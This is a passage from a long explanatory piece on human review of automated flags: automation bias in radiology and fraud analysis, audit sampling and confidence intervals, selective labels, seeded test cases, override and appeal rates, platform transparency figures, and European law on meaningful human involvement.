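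A careful employee who accepted the averaged wages would still have confirmed those findings. In another 22.5% of the reversals, the agency relied on information it got only after the original decision. In 5%, or about 340 cases (2.4% of those rechecked), it found that there had been no overpayment at all, which a more sceptical reviewer might have caught.

The agency reversed the wage-averaging findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get, so some of the reversed cases may have involved real fraud. Even so, urging staff to challenge the program would have prevented few of the errors. The agency needed to change its rule on wages and contact claimants before deciding.

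### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who form their own opinion before seeing the machine's cannot copy it, and Pesapane's first piece of advice to trainees is to work in this order. In MASAI, reviewers had to form an opinion before seeing the software's marks, but not before seeing its score.

Pesapane's own experiment, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, gives little support to having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's rating. Six radiologists each read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with AI ratings plus heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced the software. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own judgment, and abandoned a correct judgment for the wrong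 rating in 33.9% when they judged first.

With 180 cases in each arrangement, the gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. The true benefit might be as large as about 12 points, or there might be none. Radiologists who had already judged a case correctly gave up their answer about a third of the time, so forming an opinion first does not ensure that people will keep it.

People may also keep their own judgment but act on the machine's. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw deliberately wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they still classified correctly, they changed the recommended treatment to fit the AI's estimate. A fraud analyst could likewise record that a payment looks normal and still block the card.

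An organisation can prevent reviewers from quietly revising their first judgment by recording it and sending any disagreement with the machine to a second person. This works like arbitration between two readers and requires enough staff to handle those cases. The record also allows managers to ask why reviewers changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

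### Withholding the score

Another approach is to give reviewers the case without the machine's score. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested this with fraud analysts on real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, then with the model's score, and then with both the score and an explanation of it. They were most accurate with the data alone, but also slowest. Explanations recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score.

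The result supports hiding the score where accuracy matters more than speed. A team that is already behind may have to show it, because slower decisions add to the backlog.

In the running example, reviewers who cannot see a case's score still know that it was above the threshold, because the machine flagged every case in the queue. To conceal the flag, the organisation must mix in some unflagged cases. Adding one for every nine flagged cases would mean 3,200 more cases a day and about 16 more reviewers, but reviewing them would also show what the machine misses.

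Withholding the score also removes useful information. Readers in Taib and colleagues' study raised fewer false alarms when they could see the marks and scores. One compromise is to reveal the score only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and to seek a second opinion when the two differ widely.

### Explaining the machine's answer

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that a flag rests on something irrelevant. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong ratings about half as often when they had heatmaps. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the rating first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they judged first. The least experienced radiologists improved most. But the heatmaps came in the last phase, when the radiologists were reading the same 200 images for the third time, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

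*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, an earlier study from 2022, found less benefit. A heatmap alone did not make radiologists more accurate, but a heatmap combined with the software's stated certainty improved accuracy by 2.8%. The stated certainty also had the strongest influence on whether participants changed a diagnosis. This helps only if the software is less certain when it is wrong.

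Jesus and colleagues tested explanations of bank fraud scores from three programs that estimate how much each feature of a transaction, such as its amount or location, raised or lowered the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same programs with three professional fraud analysts in a set-up closer to the analysts' normal work, and found no evidence that the explanations improved their decisions. Three analysts are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the change in results shows how much the findings depend on the design of the experiment.

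The EDPS recommends that systems give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Given the results of the fraud experiments, banks have little reason to expect that an explanation alone will protect customers. Banks that want to use one should test it on flags they know to be wrong.

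### Making it equally easy to accept and reject

If rejecting a flag takes more work than accepting it, a busy reviewer has a reason to accept. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether the figure was correct. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one.

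Participants who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The extra effort seems mainly to have made people more reluctant to reject the machine's figures, right or wrong, a shift that overall accuracy alone would not have shown.

The direction of the shift depends on which decision takes more work. On Facebook, a reviewer who finds a violation must also mark which policy the post violates, so rejecting the flag saves a step. An analyst who closes a money-laundering alert avoids the work of passing it to an investigator. Both arrangements make it easier to drop a case, whereas the typing rule made it easier to accept the machine's answer.

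A simple remedy is to ask reviewers for a short reason for every decision. If each reason takes 20 seconds, the running example needs another 160 hours a day, or 23 more reviewers. It takes less time to let reviewers reject a flag with one click and leave the correct label to someone else. An organisation that considers one mistake much worse than the other may prefer to make one decision take more effort, for example by requiring more evidence to close an account than to leave it open.

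Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants in this experiment a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The sum was small and most people could not win it. Catching many of the errors also required knowledge that participants lacked, which a larger bonus would not have taught them. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules they had been given.

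### Choosing, training and rotating reviewers

People's attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any other personal characteristic that Beck and colleagues measured. About 1,200 participants had completed a survey of these attitudes a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

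This doesn't mean that an organisation should hire sceptics for every queue. In the part of the experiment that counted, four of the seven figures were wrong, which favours suspicious reviewers. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of a machine's errors and wrongly rejects 15% of its correct answers, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and rejects 5%. When four answers in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 82% of the time and the colleague 75%. When one in 20 is wrong, the colleague is right 93% of the time and the sceptic 85%. The survey also shows only that attitude and performance are correlated. Testing reviewers with seeded cases would show more directly who misses errors.

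Experience gives reviewers some protection against following a machine's mistakes. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right when the suggestion was wrong. In Pesapane's experiment, the most experienced pair still followed the wrong rating in 30% of cases when they saw the rating first, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced pair. Hiring experienced reviewers therefore reduces the problem but does not solve it, and they are the staff in shortest supply.

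The evidence for training is thin. Pesapane recommends teaching readers how the software typically fails and having them log every disagreement with it. After a year, the log would show where the tool goes wrong in their own department. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on AI in breast imaging, reports little direct evidence about cognitive biases in that setting. A short warning may not reduce over-reliance on AI. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module about AI's errors, lists a preprint by Puppart and Aru whose title reports that a short course in AI literacy did not.

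Showing reviewers errors only at the start may not help much either. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, and the difference had no meaningful effect on how they judged the next seven. But participants never learned which of their answers were right, so the experiment did not test training with feedback.

Rotation could mean moving reviewers between queues or having them work part of the week without the machine. Moving them may stop a habit of approval from forming on one type of case, and working unaided would let them keep practising their own judgment. None of the experiments with radiologists, annotators or fraud analysts tested either approach. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone, which is a reason to introduce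 unaided periods cautiously. An organisation that tries rotation could give the same cases, with known answers, to reviewers who rotate and reviewers who do not, and count how many wrong flags each group confirms.

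## Checking the work by sampling

Measures that keep reviewers independent are worthwhile only if fewer mistakes get through. An organisation cannot count its mistakes from its ordinary records, because those contain findings only for the cases that somebody investigated.

### What decided cases leave out

In the running example, suppose the reviewers are perfect and the organisation calculates the machine's recall from confirmed cases. It knows of 9,000 real cases a day, and the machine flagged all of them, so recall appears to be 100%. It is really 90%, because nobody looked at the 1,000 real cases below the threshold. If complaints later reveal half of those, the apparent figure falls only to about 95%.

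Researchers call such records selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, and medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, the scan will seem better at finding disease than it is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from credit, financial auditing, child welfare and content moderation.

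*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one that the researchers' industrial partner used every day. Investigators can check only a few payments a day, so they telephone cardholders about the riskiest ones and mark each as fraudulent or genuine. Any other payment gets a fraud label only if the cardholder disputes it. If nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month, the system records it as genuine by default, even though no investigator has checked it.

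Suppose a new scam produces 100 fraudulent payments a day. The machine flags 10, cardholders dispute 60 of the others within the month, and 30 go unnoticed. When the bank retrains its model, it labels those 30 as honest, so 30% of the scam payments in the training data are mislabeled. A scam made up of small charges that few people notice would distort the data much more.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the investigators' recent answers and another on the older, delayed labels, then combined the two. The approach worked well on more than 75 million online payments. It helps a bank keep up with changing tactics, but it cannot uncover frauds that neither the bank nor the customer noticed. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses a similar pair of classifiers and adds active learning, which chooses payments to investigate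 partly by how much the results would improve the model.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also recommend judging a fraud system by its alert precision, which is the number of frauds among the day's alerts divided by the number of alerts investigators can check. This measure suits a team with little time, but it doesn't account for missed frauds. A bank that checks 100 alerts and finds 60 frauds has an alert precision of 60% whether there were 80 frauds that day or 800.

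Statistical corrections can fill only part of the gap. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything the earlier decision-makers knew. A bank that never investigates a certain kind of payment has no investigated examples of it to give extra weight to. They propose filling some gaps with the experts' judgment where experts decide consistently. That works only if the experts are consistently right, so an organisation also has to check some of the cases it would otherwise leave uninvestigated.

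| Check | Cases examined | What it estimates | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Decided cases, drawn at random | How often reviewers are wrong | Cases the machine never flagged |
| Below-threshold sample | Unflagged cases | What the machine misses | Rare misses, unless the sample is large |
| Seeded cases | Cases with known answers, placed in the queue | How well each reviewer spots errors | Types of case missing from the test set |
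| Later outcomes | Cases that come to light afterwards | Misses with visible consequences | Mistakes nobody discovers or reports |

### Judging decided cases again

Staff draw an audit sample at random from decided cases and give it to a second person, who judges each case without seeing the first decision or the machine's score, since either could sway the judgment. Managers should not choose the cases, because they are likely to pick difficult or controversial ones.

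Accepted and rejected flags need separate samples, because the errors harm different people. Suppose the reviewers in the running example accept 12,000 flags a day and reject 16,800. Auditing 300 accepted and 300 rejected flags gives estimates of how many people suffer a wrong action and how many real cases reviewers let go, respectively. At 2 minutes a case, this takes 20 hours, about 2% of the time spent on a day's queue.

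The result is a range. If e is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96, the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method is

(e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With 30 errors in a sample of 300, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 14%. Across the 12,000 accepted flags, that is about 850 to 1,670 wrong actions a day. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. For 300 cases, that limit is about 1%.

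| Errors in the sample | True rate, sample of 300 | True rate, sample of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | up to 1.0% | up to 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 8.4% to 11.8% |

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the range. The size of the queue hardly matters, so 300 cases drawn from a million give about the same precision as 300 drawn from 28,800. But a sample that is large enough to assess the whole organisation may be far too small to assess each reviewer. In a team of 20, 300 audited cases come to 15 each, and a reviewer with two errors in 15 might have a true error rate anywhere from 4% to 38%.

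Auditors make mistakes too, and when reviewers are good, most of the recorded errors may be the auditors' own. Suppose reviewers are wrong in 2% of cases and an auditor who judges the same cases is wrong in 5%, independently of them. On yes-or-no decisions, the two will disagree in

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%

of cases, and in nearly three-quarters of those disagreements the reviewer was right. An organisation that treated every disagreement as a reviewer's error would report a rate more than three times too high. Sending the disagreements to a third person, who sees both answers in random order without names, removes much of this effect.

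### Rechecking 10% of negative slides

US rules require laboratories to partially audit each screener's work by rechecking 10% of their negative cervical slides. A supervisor or pathologist rechecks the slides, which must include some from women at higher than average risk. Cytologists have long criticised the rule as a poor way to find mistakes.

Suppose a laboratory passes 10,000 slides as negative, but 100 of them are abnormal. If it rechecks a random 1,000, that sample will include about 10 of the abnormal slides. If the second reader catches 80% of those, the laboratory corrects eight results and still reports the other 92 abnormal slides as negative.

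British laboratories instead used rapid review, a quick look at every negative slide. Rapid review of 10,000 slides takes 167 hours at a minute each, while a full second reading of 1,000 slides takes 80 hours at 4.8 minutes each. Rapid review therefore finds more errors per hour if it catches at least 17% of the missed abnormalities. Choosing the slides for full second reading from higher-risk women reduces this advantage, because missed abnormalities are more common among them.

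The 10% sample might still identify careless screeners, but slowly. Suppose two screeners each pass 1,800 slides a month as negative, and one is wrong about 0.5% of them and the other about 1%. If 180 of each screener's slides are rechecked and the recheck catches 80% of the errors among them, the chance of finding no errors that month is 49% for the better screener and 24% for the weaker one. Over the six months between reviews of their personal limits, the recheck would find an average of 4.3 errors by the better screener and 8.6 by the weaker one. That would justify a closer look at the weaker screener, but the difference could still be luck.

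### Looking below the threshold

An audit of decided cases cannot find the 1,000 real cases a day that never enter the queue. These are about one in 971 of the 971,200 unflagged cases. A random sample of 300 unflagged cases would contain none of them about 73% of the time, so finding none is the likely result even with that many missed. The organisation would have to examine about 2,900 unflagged cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Estimating the total to within about 20% would require finding about 100 real cases, and so a sample of about 97,000. At 2 minutes per case, that would take one reviewer more than 460 working days.

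Sampling by score band finds more real cases for the same effort. In the hypothetical split below, staff draw 1,000 cases from each band, and most of the missed cases have scores just below the threshold, as expected if the machine has any skill.

| Band | Unflagged cases | Real cases | Real cases expected in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 600 | 30 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 300 | 3 |
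| Lowest | 851,200 | 100 | 0.1 |

The three samples should contain about 33 real cases, whereas 3,000 cases drawn at random from the whole stream should contain three. To estimate the total number of misses, staff multiply the share of real cases in each band's sample by the size of the band and add the results. The typical error of that estimate is about 360 cases with the bands, compared with about 570 with simple random sampling.

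Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band. Its sample will contain no real cases 89% of the time, and even a sample of 1,000 with none would be compatible with about 2,550 misses in a band that size. An organisation that samples only just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did, learns nothing about a new scam or coded phrase that the machine scores as harmless. It makes sense to spend most of the effort near the threshold but also check a small random sample of everything else.

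The organisation can also use the bands to estimate how much reviewer time a lower threshold would take. Reviewing the 20,000 cases just below the threshold would take 667 hours and find 600 real cases, or a little over an hour per real case. In the middle band, each real case would take 11 hours to find. The sampled answers can be used for retraining too, so that the model learns from cases that would otherwise never have reached a reviewer.

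### Planting known cases in the queue

Airport security has the best-known example of seeded cases. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was a test and whether they caught it. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise work for a whole career without learning whether they would notice one. The tests give screeners practice and feedback, and they let supervisors score each screener on cases where the right answer is known.

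A review queue needs two kinds of seeded case, both with known answers. Correctly flagged cases test whether reviewers dismiss real problems, and wrongly flagged cases test whether they accept whatever the machine sends. Past audits can supply both, provided that at least two people agreed on the answer. The software must also intercept decisions on seeded cases so that nobody loses an account or has a payment blocked because of a test.

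Reviewers should not be able to recognise the test cases. Evans and colleagues managed this with the mammograms they added, but it becomes harder if the same images or accounts are reused, because reviewers start to remember them. Test cases also go out of date quickly in fraud and moderation, where offenders keep changing tactics, so a reviewer who scores perfectly on last year's scams may still miss many current ones.

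Individual scores take a long time to become reliable. A reviewer who gets one seeded case a day needs ten working weeks to see 50. If they catch 45 of those, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. A manager who acted on one bad week would mostly be responding to chance.

British breast screening also tests its readers outside routine work. In a scheme called PERFORMS, readers judge sets of 60 difficult mammograms whose correct answers are already known, and see how they compare with their colleagues. Everyone reads the same images, so the comparison is fairer than in routine work, where one reader may happen to get more obvious cancers than another. The sets also show readers rare kinds of cancer that they might not otherwise see for years.

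The scores measure how well readers perform when they know they are being tested and expect many cancers. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers under similar conditions than in the clinic. The sets are also small. If 20 of the 60 cases were cancers, a reader who found 18 could have a true detection rate between 70% and 97%. PERFORMS can identify a reader who needs help, but a good result does not show that a reader is equally careful late in an ordinary session.

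### Waiting for the outcome

In some settings, people eventually learn whether a case was real without sampling. Doctors diagnose interval cancers, which are found between screenings, and cardholders notice strange payments and request chargebacks to get their money back. These outcomes are good evidence because they do not depend on another reviewer's opinion of the same images or records.

Interval cancers take two or three years to accumulate, however, by which time a programme may have changed its software and some of its readers. The count of missed cancers also depends on how long the researchers wait and what they include, which largely explains why double reading caught a much smaller share of cancers at the London centres than in MASAI. Some interval cancers were too small to see, or not there at all, when the woman was screened, and radiologists have to go back to the original images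 to tell these from mistakes.

Chargebacks arrive faster but reveal only fraud that the bank let through, which customers may later dispute. An honest payment that the bank declined leaves no later trace in the records, so a bank that tuned its model on chargebacks alone would account for its misses but not its false alarms. It could estimate how often it declines honest payments by calling a random sample of customers whose payments it declined.

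For some mistakes, including most of those in money-laundering work, no later outcome reveals the error. On platforms, a harmful post in a closed group may never draw a complaint if the members like it. In these settings, sampling cases below the flagging threshold is the only one of the four checks that can estimate how many cases the system missed.

### Reading an override rate

Many organisations record how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations, since this costs nothing extra to collect. The override rate depends on both the reviewers and the machine:

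override rate = P × (1 − A) + (1 − P) × C,

where P is the machine's precision, A is the share of correct flags that reviewers accept, and C is the share of wrong flags that they reject. Perfect reviewers would have an override rate of 1 − P, or 69% in the running example. The same rate can also come from reviewers who pay no attention to the cases:

| Reviewers | Override rate | Wrong actions | Real cases let go |
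|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Reject 69% of flags at random | 69% | about 6,190 | about 6,190 |
| Reject 5% of flags at random | 5% | 18,810 | 450 |

If the organisation knows the machine's precision, a very low override rate can therefore show that reviewers are approving many wrong flags. With an override rate of 5%, reviewers reject 1,440 flags a day. Even if every flag they reject is wrong, they confirm at least 18,360 other wrong ones. But the same 5% would be unremarkable if 95% of the machine's flags were correct. Anyone who cites an override rate as proof that people are in control needs an audit sample to estimate what the rate should have been.

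Changes in the rejection rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 69% to 40% over a year, the machine may have improved, reviewers may have become more trusting, or real cases may have become more common. Setting a target for the rate would make it useless as a measure, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting cases at random.

### Where a passed sample stops applying

An error rate from an audit is an average. Suppose an organisation takes 10,000 actions. Of the 8,000 with high scores, 2.5% are wrong, and of the 2,000 with scores near the threshold, 40% are wrong. A sample that puts the overall error rate at 10% is accurate, but a person in the second group is four times as likely to suffer a mistake as that rate suggests. Israeli officers reportedly approved Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected militants, based on an overall figure from a sample. Such a figure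 can justify relying on a system in general, but it cannot establish that the decision about any particular person is correct.

The audit result also does not carry over to a different threshold. The stricter setting in the running example produced about 4,190 flags a day, of which 72% were correct. If the organisation audited at that setting and then lowered the threshold to the original one, it would add about 24,600 flags, of which only 24% are correct. The audit would not have sampled any of these cases, because they had not been flagged. Reviewers may also behave differently when they have more cases to get through and a smaller share of them are real. Each change of threshold therefore needs a new audit, and so does each new version of the model.

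Results also go out of date even when nobody changes anything. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, considers a bank that automatically approves low-scoring payments, blocks high-scoring ones and sends the rest to analysts. The bank audits a random share of the automatic decisions but learns the true answers late. Deng proves that the answers already in hand cannot by themselves guarantee anything about today's automatic decisions, because the same records are compatible with all of them being right or all of them being wrong. To guarantee anything, the bank must assume a limit on how quickly the error rate can change.

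In Deng's method, managers choose that limit before seeing the audit results. The bank may automate a score range only if

U + L × a ≤ α,

where U is the upper limit on the error rate from the audits, L is the fastest change the managers allow for, a is the average age of the audits, and α is the highest error rate they will accept. Take an α of 1%. With perfectly fresh audits, the bank would need 299 checked cases without a single error. If the audits are 30 days old on average and the error rate might rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the audits must show a rate below 0.7%, which takes 427 clean cases. At 100 days old, the allowance uses up the whole 1%, and no number of clean audits is enough. Deng's own requirements are stricter, because the method spreads its confidence over every threshold and date that the bank tests.

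If the real error rate changes faster than managers assumed, the guarantee weakens by the difference. Deng gives no way to find the right value of L from the scores, since the scores can stay the same while the underlying frauds change.

Audits also take time from the people who do ordinary review. On three sets of financial data, with no allowance for change, Deng's method automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of decisions. People still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, including audits, so audits made up more than half of the reviewing in the third set. Too few audits delay the bank's automation, and too many use up the time it was supposed to save. Deng simulated the audits on historical data with known answers, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a real bank would achieve. The trade-off would apply to any organisation that automates most of its decisions and cuts its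 review staff to match. TikTok, for example, had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, according to Social Media Today.

### What platforms publish

Meta has long used a version of the below-threshold sample to publish a measure it calls prevalence. Its staff draw a random sample of views on Facebook or Instagram, check whether the content viewed broke a rule, and report the share that did. A post seen a million times is therefore a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. If 5 views in a sample of 10,000 contained a violation, the estimate would be 0.05%, with a range from 0.02% to 0.12%.

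Prevalence measures the violating content users still see after moderation, whether the machine missed it, a reviewer approved it or nobody had reviewed it yet. It does not measure how many posts Meta removed by mistake, since removed posts get no further views. A company could lower its prevalence by removing more of everything.

In January 2025 Meta said that it had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. That would be 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes for every million removals. Meta released the estimate when it announced that it would relax its enforcement, so it had some reason to stress its past errors. The wide range also looks more like a judgment than the result of a large audit.

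Since then, EU rules have required large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a common format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first such figures, for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
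| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The companies calculated these figures themselves, and some cannot be taken literally. YouTube's recall would imply that its systems catch about one violation in 670. Its 98.9% accuracy would be consistent with that if only about 1% of the items it counted were violations, because a system that flags almost nothing is still right about the items that aren't violations. Facebook's 100% accuracy alongside a recall of 52% has the same explanation.

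TikTok's 97.6% figure needs careful reading because the company presents it as evidence of quality. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that this share of its automated decisions was "confirmed as correct", but the quote doesn't specify who confirmed them or how. TikTok removed about 112 million items in that half-year, 93.8% of them automatically. Even if 97.6% of those automatic removals were correct, about 2.5 million were wrong.

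TikTok's earlier method of measuring accuracy calls for caution because it could miss wrongful removals that users did not successfully appeal. In its September 2023 report, TikTok (2023) said that the relevant measure of its automated systems was the outcome of users' appeals against automatic removals. If 10 of every 100 removals are wrong and one in five of the affected users appeals successfully, the company reverses two decisions and can report 98% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.1% for the second half of 2024. A year later, under the new EU format, the rate was 91.8%. A drop this large is probably due more to a change in the calculation than to worse software.

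TikTok's recall figure also looks odd, since 93.8% is exactly the share of removals that it made automatically. If the company calculated recall this way, the figure leaves out every violating post that both the software and the moderators missed. The accuracy figure supports this reading, because with a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8%, accuracy can be as low as 91.8% only if the calculation includes almost none of the harmless posts that the systems correctly left up. If so, TikTok's recall measures the share of removals made by software rather than people, and outsiders can't use it to estimate how much harmful material stays up.

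Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures cannot all describe a single set of decisions, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. Averaging separate results, such as those for different countries, could produce the mismatch.

Language coverage is incomplete too. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Auditing each language separately takes more work, since 300 cases in each of 24 languages comes to 7,200, but an overall figure can hide the fact that a system works well in English and badly in Maltese.

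Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the EU asked for the wrong numbers. Its law mostly requires counts of removals, appeals and complaints. People must judge a sample of posts to estimate what share of the removed posts broke a rule, or what share of the rule-breaking posts the platform found. Davy, who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva, says that companies already calculate such figures for their own use. In 2019 a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish both measures, known as precision and recall, for human as well as automated decisions. Facebook answered that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures.

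The common format partly answers the criticism, since platforms now report precision and recall. But the figures cover only automated systems, so the public still cannot compare them with the error rate of human moderators or find out how much violating content both miss. Davy's complaint that the rules do not define the measures also remains valid, as the TikTok and YouTube figures illustrate. The companies' objection has some merit, because two careful moderators can disagree about a post. A platform could address this by publishing its auditors' rate of disagreement alongside the error rate.

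Outsiders cannot yet check the platforms' decisions by sampling. The EU database held 630 million decisions from the eight platforms for the second half of 2025, but according to Trujillo and colleagues its entries do not link to the posts concerned. A researcher who draws 300 decisions at random therefore cannot tell whether they were right. Davy suggests that a newer part of the law, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, may eventually allow them to examine some of the internal figures.

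## Appeals, records and who answers for mistakes

Auditing a sample of decisions shows how often an organisation makes mistakes, but it corrects only the cases in the sample. In an appeal, someone objects to a decision, another reviewer looks at the case again, and the organisation may restore a post, pay a claim or unblock a card. If staff record why each decision changed, they also learn which rules and which parts of the model produce mistakes.

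An appeal can correct a mistake only if the person affected knows about the decision, knows how to object and thinks it worth the trouble. A bank customer whom an analyst has wrongly reported for money laundering doesn't know to object, because the bank is not allowed to tell them. People who benefit from a mistake, such as a fraudster whose payment went through, have no reason to complain. Appeals therefore correct wrong actions far more often than missed cases. Platforms are a partial exception, since EU law lets someone who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up.

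### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Let w be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and b the share of correctly treated people who appeal. If the people who hear appeals never err, the share of appeals that succeed is

w × a ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × b).

Take 1,000 removed posts, 100 of them removed by mistake:

| Who appeals | Appeals | Successful | Mistakes left uncorrected |
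|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of wrongly treated users, 5% of the others | 85 | 47% | 60 |
| 10% of wrongly treated users, 5% of the others | 55 | 18% | 90 |
| 10% of wrongly treated users, 1% of the others | 19 | 53% | 90 |

The error rate is 10% in every row, but the system with the highest success rate leaves 90 of its 100 mistakes uncorrected.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems since the law took effect. That percentage is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because users who knew they had broken a rule probably appealed less often, and many wrongly treated users never appealed. The platforms also judged their own decisions, so some of the 70% they upheld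 may have been mistakes too. The number of reversals, almost 50 million in two years, is more informative than the percentage.

Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, now covers six platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), between April 2025 and March 2026 it decided 2,907 disputes after looking at the content, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

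| Platform's decision | Disputes decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | under 150 | 35% |

The overall figure mostly reflects content that platforms left up, and campaign groups brought many of those cases in bulk. Three groups that monitor hate speech accounted for more than 1,000 of the decisions, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without them the disagreement rate would be about 54%. Such groups look for posts that they think the platform misjudged, so their cases are weak evidence of how often platforms misjudge reported posts in general, but they can still help show where to look for errors. The Centre agreed with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed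 or that the platform had not assessed.

Platforms also affect which disputes are counted. In another 7,378 disputes, mostly about suspended accounts, the Centre never received the content and ruled for the user by default. It leaves these out of the 59% because including them would raise the rate to 88% without anyone having looked at the cases. The remaining cases are largely those where a platform chose to send the content or could find it. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and nobody outside the company knows how the rest would have been decided on review.

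The Centre's decisions take 65 days on average and do not bind the platforms. The three groups' appeals exposed probable mistakes, but the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform carried out one of its roughly 1,000 decisions on them.

### When the law treats human review as real

Several European laws let organisations use automated decisions more freely if a person takes part, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do.

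| Law | Requirement | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits decisions with serious effects that rest "solely" on automated processing | In force since 2018 |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Counts a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement" | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints | In force for all platforms it covers since February 2024 |
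| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems and override them | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

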